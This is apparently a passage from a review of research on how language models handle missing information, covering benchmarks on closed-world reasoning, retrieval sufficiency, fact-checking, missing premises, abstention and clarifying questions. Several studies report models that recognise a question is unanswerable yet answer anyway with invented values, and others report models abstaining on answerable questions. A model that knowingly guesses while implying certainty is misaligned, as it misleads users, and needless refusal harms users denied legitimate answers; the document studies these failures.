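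The other 267 sets use drug labels. In one, the model must say whether the warnings and precautions section of the atropine label contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model gets the whole section, one subsection, or the label's opening "Highlights", which include a notice that they are not complete. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models were right for 95–100% of the whole sections, all of the subsections and 85–100% of the Highlights. Adding a sentence that states what a partial record leaves out can therefore prevent many errors.

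### Larger models

There seem to be no published CROWN-QA results for the strongest models. The closest study of larger models is *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), but its prompts state which kinds of fact the record lists in full. In one scenario, a software service may go live if it has passed its unit tests and has approval. The service has passed its tests, but the record doesn't mention approval. The correct answer to whether it may go live is "unknown" in an open world and "no" in a closed one.

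Each scenario appears in three versions, with open, closed and locally closed rules. In 192 of the 320 scenarios, the correct answer depends on the rule. The first column of figures shows how often a model got all three versions of those 192 scenarios right. The second shows how often it answered "no" when the locally closed rule required it. The third comes from a variant in which the model has to approve, deny or ask for information. It shows how often the model asked when it should have denied. All figures are percentages.

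| Model | All three versions right | Correct local "no" | Needless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.3 | 99.7 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 78.5 | 57.0 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4 | 62.2 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.8 | 49.7 | 21.1 |
| Mistral Small | 27.6 | 31.6 | 39.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 18.2 | 4.5 | 45.6 |

The main error here was under-closure, which means answering "unknown" when the local rule implies "no". Both DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium often made this error, although they always answered "unknown" when the rule left the answer unsettled. Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score suggests that the questions are clear. Maverick did poorly at finding deleted lines in AbsenceBench, so noticing that information is missing and interpreting its absence seem to be separate skills.

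In another variant, the model receives one source that is complete for certain facts and one that is incomplete. DeepSeek V4 Flash treated a fact's absence from the incomplete source as a "no" in 29.7% of the relevant cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro never did this, but it failed to infer a "no" from the complete source in 14.5%. Models also struggled when the rules changed during a conversation. After the list of facts that a source fully covered was shortened, Mistral Medium withdrew a correct "no" in a third of the cases where the relevant fact was still on the list.

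Models make opposite errors on the two benchmarks, probably partly because the tasks differ. CROWN-QA requires a model to infer coverage from ordinary language, while ClosureBench requires it to follow a formal rule. Belardinelli and colleagues generated their scenarios from templates and acknowledge that these test whether models follow stated rules, not how they reason about real records.

Stronger models also sometimes label false statements "unknown". In *QMFOL* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort did this for 5.7% of the false statements, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate on them. But those statements are false because they contradict the premises, so the result is only indirect evidence about how such models treat missing facts.

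### Whether the retrieved text is enough

Many systems use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program searches a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds into the model's prompt. The model should then judge whether the passages are enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it supports a definite, plausible answer, even if that answer is wrong. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because Paris could be the one in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

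Models can make this judgement fairly well when asked for it directly. On 115 difficult examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. But when models were asked to answer questions, they abstained less often if they were given retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, since the passages often contained the answer, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient.

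A system that refused to answer whenever the passages were insufficient would lose many correct answers. The leading models of 2024 were right in 35–62% of such cases, because they had learned the answer in training, filled in a missing step or guessed correctly. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when to answer. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 2–10%, depending on the model.

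Under their definition, incomplete information is insufficient, so a partial index shouldn't support a "no". But most of their questions are about a particular fact, such as a person's country, and a passage without that fact looks unhelpful. By contrast, a list of titles without the phrase in question looks like an answer, so it's easier to miss that the list is incomplete.

### "Not enough information" in fact-checking

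Automated fact-checkers face the same choice when they label a claim, usually as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". They can wrongly label a claim "refuted" when they have only failed to find evidence for it. Columbia Journalism Review reports that *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, a few hours after US forces had seized him. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." *Wired* attributed such errors to the models' training data, which end at a certain date. Those data would lack any report of the capture whether or not it took place, so the missing report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way.

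One remedy is to forbid judges from inferring "no" from "not listed". *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that turns a model's knowledge into encyclopedia articles, checks the claims with a prompt that allows "refuted" only if the evidence contradicts the claim. The prompt includes the reminder that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Without this rule, according to *LLMpedia*, a naive judge treats a missing mention as a refutation and overcounts false claims. The rule is sensible for minor details, which most sources leave out.

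The rule would be wrong for a video claiming that an asteroid had hit the moon, an example in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026). The model that correctly judged the video fake reasoned that such an event would be major news around the world. A news search would find reports of a real event like that almost 100% of the time, so finding none is strong evidence that it didn't happen. A fact-checker needs to estimate this rate for each claim rather than follow a fixed rule in either direction.

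Training can also teach a model the wrong lesson about missing evidence. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained small fact-checking models on examples where "not enough information" always came with an empty placeholder. The models learned to recognise the placeholder perfectly, but when they were given on-topic passages that didn't settle the claim, they never chose "not enough information" and mostly answered "supported".

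The language model Qwen2.5-7B recognised 96.3% of 54 such difficult cases before extra training, partly because it labelled evidence as insufficient too often. After training on placeholders, it recognised 1.1%. Training on several kinds of insufficient evidence together kept the figure at 85.6% and made the model better at recognising refuted claims.

A verdict of "not enough information" doesn't always mean that evidence is missing. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims through a system built on a 9-billion-parameter model. When the system searched small collections, where the evidence was easy to find, its simplest version gave this verdict to 34 claims that had a definite answer. The model had received all the necessary evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those, and a program that checks verdicts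 changed its answer to this verdict on the other 18.

One of these claims was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The model correctly explained that the evidence refuted the claim, but gave "supported" as its verdict. The checking program found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". A user who saw only the final label would wrongly conclude that the search had failed. Real search failures also occur, and accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points when the system had to search full collections.

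Newer commercial models still make many errors. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested six models on 1,738 claims from chatbot answers to Japanese questions. The correct label for 559 claims was "not enough information", almost always because pages were available but didn't settle the matter. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had average F1 scores of about 0.7 across the three labels when they had to find the relevant passage among up to ten pages. These averages don't show how often either model confused a missing answer with a refutation.

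### Tests with the psychologists' arguments

In all these tests, the model answers with a label, so they can't show whether its confidence changes by the right amount when evidence is missing. The dialogues Oaksford and Hahn gave to people, about drugs with no observed side effects, would be a natural way to test this. No published study appears to have given them, or similar arguments from ignorance, to language models.

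In related work, *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a task about base rates, the prior probabilities in Bayes' rule. The models did about as well as people but reasoned more rigidly. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), models became less confident in their answers after reading irrelevant evidence. Irrelevant evidence should not change a model's confidence, so such a model might also become less confident after a search that could not have found anything.

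An examiner could test this directly by describing the same failed search with different detection rates and asking a model for a probability each time. The scenarios would need to be new, because the ghost and drug-trial examples are probably in the models' training data.

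## Recognising that a question cannot be answered

Sometimes the question itself omits information needed to answer it. In a school arithmetic problem, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices. How many slices are left? The problem doesn't give the number of slices in the whole pizza. If there were n slices, 5n/12 − 2 are left, so the answer would be 3 for a pizza with 12 slices and 8 for one with 24.

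The number of slices is a *missing premise*: a fact that a question needs for a unique answer and does not supply. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define it formally. Let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to question Q that follow from the premises P, and let P′ be the same premises with one removed. The removed premise is missing in this sense if

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

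where the bars stand for the number of answers in the set.

The right response to the pizza problem is *abstention*, which means declining to give a definite answer by saying that it cannot be known or that information is missing. The model must detect that the number of slices is missing and then abstain for that reason. A model may answer "3" because it never detects the gap, or because it detects the gap but assumes 12 slices anyway. These two failures produce the same wrong answer but need different remedies.

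### Long reasoning about a missing number

Fan and colleagues used three methods to create questions with missing premises. They wrote 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" They gave 300 simple word problems the wrong final question, so a story about cookies might end with a question about pencils. They also removed one number from each of 582 problems in GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and one necessary condition from each of 58 competition problems.

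The table shows how often some of the models abstained on the GSM8K problems with a missing number, and how many tokens they wrote on average for these problems and for the complete versions.

| Model | Abstained | Tokens, number missing | Tokens, complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 54.5% | 103 | 156 |
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 44.0% | 219 | 246 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |
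| o3-mini (reasoning) | 23.7% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |
| s1.1-32B (reasoning) | 16.0% | 5,024 | 1,896 |

Most reasoning models wrote far more when a number was missing and still abstained less often than the other models, though OpenAI's o1 had the highest abstention rate in the table. DeepSeek-R1 did even worse on the formulas, abstaining only 6% of the time. When asked only "What is the value of a?", it reasoned for thousands of tokens and answered 2.

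Much of this extra text was repetitive. The models restated the question, suggested what the user might have meant, and made assumptions and then raised objections to them. DeepSeek-R1 used the words "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per response when the problem was missing a number, compared with about 4 times when it was complete.

Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o to check each step of the models' reasoning for signs that they had detected the gap. In 95.5% of the GSM8K cases, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the problem could be solved, usually by about the second step. In most of these cases it still went on to give an answer. The 95.5% figure probably overstates how well the model detects gaps, because a single doubtful sentence was enough to count and a model that expressed doubt about every problem would score 100%.

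Training can easily pass this habit from one model to another. Fan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on only 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the unsolvable formulas. It then wrote longer answers to GSM8K problems and abstained less often. They suspect that the habit originates in *reinforcement learning*, in which a model generates many responses and learns to produce the ones that earn a high score, or reward. If training rewards correct answers and barely limits length, the model isn't penalised for long, fruitless reasoning.

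### A wider test

Missing numbers are only one reason to abstain. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets that cover six reasons:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question assumes something false, as in "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?"
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context lacks a necessary detail. For example, someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.
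- It is unclear what the user means.

The main measure is recall, which is how often the model abstained when it should have. An LLM judge classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

Two of the reasoning models in the test were made by giving ordinary models extra training in reasoning, so comparing each with its original shows the effect of that training.

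| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| The same after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| The same after reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

Reasoning training made both models slightly more accurate but lowered their recall by an average of 24 percentage points. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. Letting s1.1 reason longer raised its accuracy on maths and science questions, but its recall stayed the same or fell. For o1, more reasoning had no consistent effect.

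How often a model abstains depends heavily on how much information is missing. On AbstentionBench's version of GSM8K, which removes the whole story and leaves only the final question, o1 abstained 95% of the time. In Fan and colleagues' test, which removes one number, it abstained 55.7% of the time. The gap is obvious when the whole prompt is "How many slices are left?", but a story with one number removed still looks like a normal problem.

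Kirichenko and colleagues also let the judge read the models' reasoning along with their final answers. Recall rose because the reasoning contained more expressions of uncertainty, but precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate) fell. The models were therefore expressing doubt even about questions they could answer, which is a reason to be cautious about Fan and colleagues' figure of 95.5%.

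A system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that described when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

### Noticing without abstaining

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, from which the pizza problem comes, measure the two steps separately. For questions with missing information, they define

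detection rate = responses that recognise the gap / all responses

abstention rate = responses that abstain / all responses

abstention at detection = responses that recognise the gap and abstain / responses that recognise the gap

An LLM judge reads the reasoning to decide whether the model recognised the gap. The judge agreed with human annotators on about 96% of 300 responses.

Before any extra training, the reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognised the gap in 52.9% of the questions. It abstained on 21.1% of them all and answered 31.8% despite recognising the gap. Its abstention at detection, the share of recognised gaps on which it abstained, was therefore 40%.

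*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by examining what happens inside models. It reports that reasoning models internally recognise whether a problem can be solved, but fail to abstain when it can't.

Gu and colleagues then applied ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded Qwen3 for abstaining when information was missing and for answering correctly otherwise. The abstention rate rose to 63.6%. The new detection rate is 77.8% in the paper's text but 69.4% in its results tables, so the model abstained on either 82% or 92% of the gaps it recognised. Either way, most of its remaining errors now came from missing a gap rather than from recognising one and ignoring it.

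### Why guessing pays

How people score models may explain why a model would answer a question despite detecting that it is probably unanswerable. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank. They told DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

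Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points, and abstaining earns 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

Answering has an expected score above zero only if p > k/(1 + k), where p is the model's confidence and k is the penalty for a wrong answer. The model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% confident if the penalty is 1, more than 75% if it is 3, and more than 90% if it is 9. The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so any guess with a chance of being right is better than abstaining.

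In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two models each know 70 of the answers. The first abstains on the other 30, while the second guesses and gets 6 of them right. The second scores 76 to the first's 70 if wrong answers carry no penalty, but only 52 if each wrong answer loses a point.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details. They argue that adding a few special tests of honesty would not help much as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing. They propose changing the main benchmarks to penalise errors and to state the required confidence level in the instructions.

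The same arithmetic applies to missing premises. Suppose a model is 95% sure that a problem lacks a necessary number, but thinks it would have an 80% chance of answering correctly if the problem is complete. If wrong answers carry no penalty, answering has an expected score of 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, while declining to answer scores 0. A model trained with such scores could therefore learn to recognise gaps and answer anyway.

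This argument about incentives does not show that incentives caused any particular model's behaviour. But the experiment with Qwen3 supports the argument, since rewarding abstention tripled the abstention rate.

### Judging before solving

Gu and colleagues' own method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The model first lists the information given and what must be found, then checks whether anything is missing, and finally writes "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE". For the pizza problem, it notes that the total number of slices is missing and writes "UNANSWERABLE". After reaching that conclusion for any question, the model must immediately stop reasoning and tell the user what is missing. Otherwise, it solves the problem as usual.

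The model first learns this format from 1,091 examples and is then trained with reinforcement learning. The reward includes one point for the correct format and one for a verdict consistent with the final response. It includes a task score only if the model earns both points.

| Question | Verdict and response | Format | Consistency | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise missing | "Unanswerable", abstains | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
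| Premise missing | "Answerable", answers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Premise missing | "Unanswerable", answers anyway | 1 | 0 | none | 1 |
| Complete | "Answerable", answers correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Complete | "Answerable", answers wrongly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Complete | "Unanswerable", abstains | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

An adjustment of up to 0.1 points in either direction applies only to failures. It favours shorter responses when the model should have abstained and longer ones when it should have solved the problem.

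This reward makes it costly to recognise a gap and answer anyway, which earns even less than missing the gap. It also discourages needless abstention. Ignoring the small adjustment for length, let g be the probability that a premise is missing, and q the chance of a correct answer if the question is complete. Abstaining has an expected task score of 2g − 1, and answering has one of (1 − g)q. Abstaining is therefore better only if

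g > (1 + q) / (2 + q)

A model that is sure to solve any complete problem should abstain only if it is more than two-thirds sure that something is missing.

But the reward does not train a model to admit that it lacks knowledge. If a complete question is too hard for the model, a wrong answer scores 2 and abstaining scores 1. Kalai and colleagues' objection to rewarding guesses therefore also applies to this method for every question with a definite answer.

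The next table gives the results, in percent, for both models in the study. The prompt in the third row of each group told the model to first check whether it had all the necessary information. The last column covers only the complete questions that the model answered.

| Model | Method | Gaps detected | Abstained | Abstained when detected | Complete questions answered | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
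| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | None | 45.3 | 18.6 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 91.8 |
| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.7 | 52.7 | 81.4 | 99.4 | 90.3 |
| | Prompt | 56.5 | 52.7 | 93.3 | 99.6 | 89.1 |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 99.8 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | None | 52.9 | 21.1 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 69.4 | 63.6 | 91.7 | 99.0 | 96.1 |
| | Prompt | 72.8 | 65.8 | 90.4 | 98.8 | 94.0 |
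| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 99.3 | 94.7 | 93.4 |

With Judge-Then-Solve, both models abstained nearly every time they recognised a gap. They used about 350 tokens on these questions, down from more than 2,600. But Qwen3 still missed 27% of the gaps, about as many as with the prompt alone.

The prompt did surprisingly well. It raised abstention as much as ordinary reinforcement learning did, and it requires no training at all.

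Gu and colleagues describe the drop in performance on complete questions as mild, but it is larger than it appears in the last column, which leaves out needless abstentions. Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of all complete questions that each model answered correctly. With Judge-Then-Solve, this share fell from about 92% to 80% for the DeepSeek model and from about 98% to 88% for Qwen3.

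Whether that is a good trade depends on how often questions lack a premise. If failing to abstain is as bad as losing a correct answer, Judge-Then-Solve beats ordinary reinforcement learning for Qwen3 only when more than about 43% of questions lack a premise. For the DeepSeek model, the threshold is about 21%. Most users probably ask incomplete questions less often than that. In medicine, however, an unsupported answer can do much more harm than an unnecessary refusal, so the method could be worthwhile even if few questions lack a premise.

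The researchers trained each model only once with each method, mainly on mathematics. The test questions also covered history, science and medical diagnosis, so the improvement extends beyond the type of problem used in training.

### How people compare

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) gave people some of the same kinds of question. They recruited 126 participants online and analysed the responses of the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person saw six questions, some about mathematics and some about common sense. For each one, they chose "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", then typed an answer or explained what was missing.

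People recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, although they were better at recognising answerable ones. They spent about as long on both kinds.

The researchers also tested reasoning models from six families, telling them in the prompt that information might be missing. All of them abstained less reliably than the people did. Overall, they answered complete questions more reliably than they abstained on unanswerable ones. Versions of the same models without reasoning training abstained more reliably than they answered, which agrees with the comparison in AbstentionBench.

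The comparison with people is not quite fair, however. The participants had seen an example of an unanswerable question and had a button for it on every trial, whereas the models had to abstain in their own words. Pressing the button is closer to detecting a gap than to abstaining, and the experiment can't show how often people would notice a gap and answer anyway without the button. A third of the participants were excluded for failing the attention check, so the results describe careful readers.

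People who answered unanswerable questions often made different assumptions from the models. For example, a person asked who the prime minister is might name the prime minister of their own country. The models were more likely to invent a typical value for a missing number, such as the number of students on a campus, and use it in a calculation.

### Rewarding an early stop

Tsvilodub and colleagues also looked for the first sentence in each model's reasoning that mentioned missing information. On questions that called for abstention, that sentence came within roughly the first quarter of the reasoning, but the models kept reasoning when they could have stopped there.

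The researchers therefore designed a reward for stopping soon after that sentence. If the reasoning has n sentences and sentence k is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

where accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or an appropriate abstention, and 0 otherwise. If the model never mentions missing information, the last term is zero.

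Suppose a model first mentions the missing slices in sentence 10. Its reward is 0.625 if it abstains after 40 sentences, about 0.92 if it abstains after 12, and only 0.125 if it writes 40 sentences and then answers "3". A model could also raise its reward by delaying the first mention until just before the end, but the researchers found that the first mention did not move later.

Three models with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion were trained. The paper's abstract reports that abstention improved by 14.7% on average, while its results section gives a gain of 17.5 percentage points. The reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points.

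The reward for stopping early does not seem to be the main reason the models abstain better. Rewarding accuracy alone also improved abstention, and it did so more on the AbstentionBench questions. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter models, separating questions that are subjective or have a false premise from the rest.

| Reward | Abstained: subjective or false premise | Abstained: other | Correct: subjective or false premise | Correct: other |
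|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46% | 69% | 64% | 72% |
| Accuracy and early stopping | 61% | 77% | 66% | 72% |
| Accuracy only | 73% | 85% | 56% | 69% |

When rewarded for stopping early, these models wrote less and kept their accuracy on answerable questions. The experiment does not show whether larger models would benefit similarly.

### Abstaining too often

A model that always says "I don't know" has perfect abstention recall but is useless. *Over-abstention* is abstaining on an answerable question. It resembles under-closure, where a model answers "unknown" although a complete record supports "no".

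Kirichenko and colleagues found that models rarely abstained when they should have answered. Precision, the share of abstentions that were correct, was close to 100% on most datasets. But precision depends on the proportion of unanswerable questions, which is half in some of their datasets. Qwen3 with Judge-Then-Solve abstained on 72.4% of questions with missing information and 5.3% of complete ones. At those rates, if 500 of 1,000 questions had missing information, it would abstain correctly on 362 and needlessly on about 27. If only 50 did, it would abstain correctly on about 36 and needlessly on about 50, so most of its abstentions would be mistakes.

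Training can easily make a model abstain too often. After learning the Judge-Then-Solve format from examples, but before reinforcement learning, Qwen3 answered only 76.8% of the complete questions. Methods that interrupt the model can have the same problem. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the method from *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, which monitors a model's internal activity and prompts it to abstain when the question seems unanswerable. The over-abstention rate was 33.3% with this method. When the same model was instead trained to stop early, the rate was 18.4%, and the model also abstained correctly more often.

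A model can sometimes give a partial answer when a question lacks the information needed for a definite one. It could answer the pizza problem by saying that the number of slices is missing, but that a pizza with n slices would leave 5n/12 − 2 slices. This is more useful than "I cannot answer", and AbstentionBench's definition of abstention allows it. Judge-Then-Solve, by contrast, calculated the reward partly with an LLM judge that was instructed to count "a number or formula with variables" as a failure to abstain. A model trained this way may learn to withhold the most informative answer that the question allows.

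## Asking for the missing information

A model that recognises that information is missing can often do better by asking for it than by abstaining, because the user may know it. In the pizza problem, the model could ask how many slices there were. But a question interrupts the user and may delay the work.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the model's best guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs L, and a question costs c. Guessing then has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. If the user's reply would settle the matter, the model should ask when

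(1 − p)L > c

Suppose an assistant is writing a sales report and doesn't know which year the user means. A wrong guess would waste 60 minutes, and asking would take 5. If the assistant is 70% sure of the year, guessing would waste an average of 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes, so it should ask. If it is 95% sure, the average is only 3 minutes, so it should guess and state its assumption. The two options are equally good at about 92%.

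Stating the assumption also reduces the time lost to a wrong guess. If the user sees the wrong year at the top of the report and corrects it at once, the mistake may waste 10 minutes instead of 60. With a 70% chance that the guess is right, the expected loss is then 3 minutes, and the question is no longer worth asking.

This doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone. If a wrong dose of a drug is as bad as losing 100 hours of work, a five-minute question is worthwhile unless the model is more than 99.9% sure the dose is right. Medicine is therefore an important area for testing whether models ask. The benchmark MediQ (2024) does this with clinical cases in which the model can ask for missing facts about the patient.

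The rule also assumes that the question always obtains the missing fact. If it does so only with probability a, and otherwise changes nothing, the model should ask when a(1 − p)L > c. In the first example, a poorly chosen question with a 25% chance of success takes 5 minutes and saves only 4.5 on average. A model therefore has to identify which question would supply the missing fact, as well as detect that something is missing.

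### Choosing the right question

Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, tested whether models can choose the right question. They wrote complete problems as variables and constraints, then withheld one value that the answer depends on. In a simple case, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must find how many are left:

y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1

The model chooses between asking for x₀, asking for x₁ and asking nothing. Only asking for x₀ is correct, because its value is unknown and would determine y. The same check works for every option in every problem, so nobody has to judge whether a question is good.

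The logic problems give rules about an imaginary person, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and the model chooses which of Alice's properties to ask about. In the planning problems, the model is shown a partly hidden arrangement of blocks and chooses which missing fact would determine the shortest way to rearrange them. The table shows how often models chose correctly, in percent.

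| Model | Arithmetic, as equations | Arithmetic, in words | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 98.0 | 91.3 | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 96.7 | 84.7 | 37.4 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 96.7 | 86.8 | 27.4 | 24.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.7 | 91.3 | 30.1 | 7.5 |

The arithmetic problems have 3.5 variables on average, compared with 38 for the logic problems and 46 for the planning problems. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

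Models had trouble choosing the right question to ask even on logic problems they could solve once they had the missing fact. When Li and colleagues counted only those problems, a model's score for choosing the question rose by about one point at most.

Recognising that a problem was incomplete also correlated only weakly with choosing the right question, at 0.09 in logic, 0.11 in planning, and 0.26 to 0.29 in arithmetic. This suggests that the two skills are partly separate. The planning figure is weak evidence, though, because GPT-4o said "not sure" about only 0.7% of the planning problems when it was the right answer for 41.8%, and a skill shown that rarely can't correlate strongly with another.

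### Training a model to ask

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models to ask for missing information. In one of its problems, Olivia answers all ten questions in a contest and scores 29. In the original version, a correct answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 2, so she got 7 right. The incomplete version leaves out both point values. The training distinguishes five kinds of response.

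| Response | Example | Reward in training | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing premise | "How many points does each answer gain or lose?" | 1.0 | 100 |
| Answers conditionally | "(29 + 10w)/(r + w), if a right answer gains r points and a wrong one loses w" | 0.6 | 75 |
| Abstains | "The problem doesn't give the points." | 0.3 | 50 |
| States an assumption | "Assuming 5 points gained and 2 lost, 7." | −0.3 | 25 |
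| Invents the premise silently | "7" | −1.0 | 0 |

To create the incomplete problems, a model maps out which conditions each step of a solution depends on, damages one that the answer needs, and rewrites the problem so that it still reads naturally. This produced 120,000 training problems. The benchmark has 274 others, which human experts verified. It covers six kinds of defect:

- A relationship disappears. A seating puzzle no longer says who sits between whom, only who sits "with" whom.
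- A relationship becomes vague. "His wife's father's son" turns into a member of the wife's father's extended family.
- A number disappears, as in the contest.
- Something unrelated replaces part of a condition. For example, an unexplained z takes the place of c in two equations, but the question still asks about c.
- An irrelevant qualifier replaces a useful one. A clue about someone who avoids the colour white now applies only "when it is raining".
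- A condition becomes too narrow. A definition covers only numbers below 10, but the question needs it for 11.

The next table compares the models' average benchmark scores after different kinds of training.

| Reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.8 | 29.2 | 3.3 |
| Correct answers to complete problems | 8.7 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Correct answers, and "I don't know" when a premise is missing | 48.7 | 49.4 | 51.3 |
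| Correct answers, and the five-level reward | 51.7 | 57.2 | 53.6 |

Rewarding only correct answers made both Qwen models much worse at handling missing premises, as expected from the argument about guessing in exams. The five-level reward gave the best scores and only slightly reduced Qwen3 8B's accuracy on complete problems. The model solved 91.5% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 93.9% after being rewarded only for correct answers and 88.0% after being trained to say "I don't know". Without any of this training, GPT-5 scored 20.1 on the benchmark.

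However, a model that abstained every time would score 50, so the best models do only slightly better. The advantage over training to say "I don't know" is 2 to 8 points on a scale that matches the reward, which favours the model trained on that reward, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody replies to the models' questions, so the benchmark can't show whether asking led to better answers.

The reward is also always higher for a question than for a stated assumption, although the cost rule favours the assumption when the guess is probably right or a mistake would do little harm. A formula can be better than a question too, since a user who knows the points can work out Olivia's result without another exchange. This training does reward such formulas, unlike Judge-Then-Solve.

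### Agents with incomplete instructions

Agents often discover a gap only after starting work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 coding and database tasks with three to five gaps each. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated colleague, who supplies the missing fact if the question is about one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

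The table shows the percentage of tasks that some of the agents solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the facts supplied and then when they had to ask for missing ones. The last two columns show the percentage of gaps they asked about and the percentage of their questions that were relevant.

| Task | Model | Solved with all facts | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps asked about | Relevant questions |
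|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 |
| Coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 |

Scores fall so steeply partly because one unfilled gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four only 14% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking, so guesses succeed less often than they would in everyday work.

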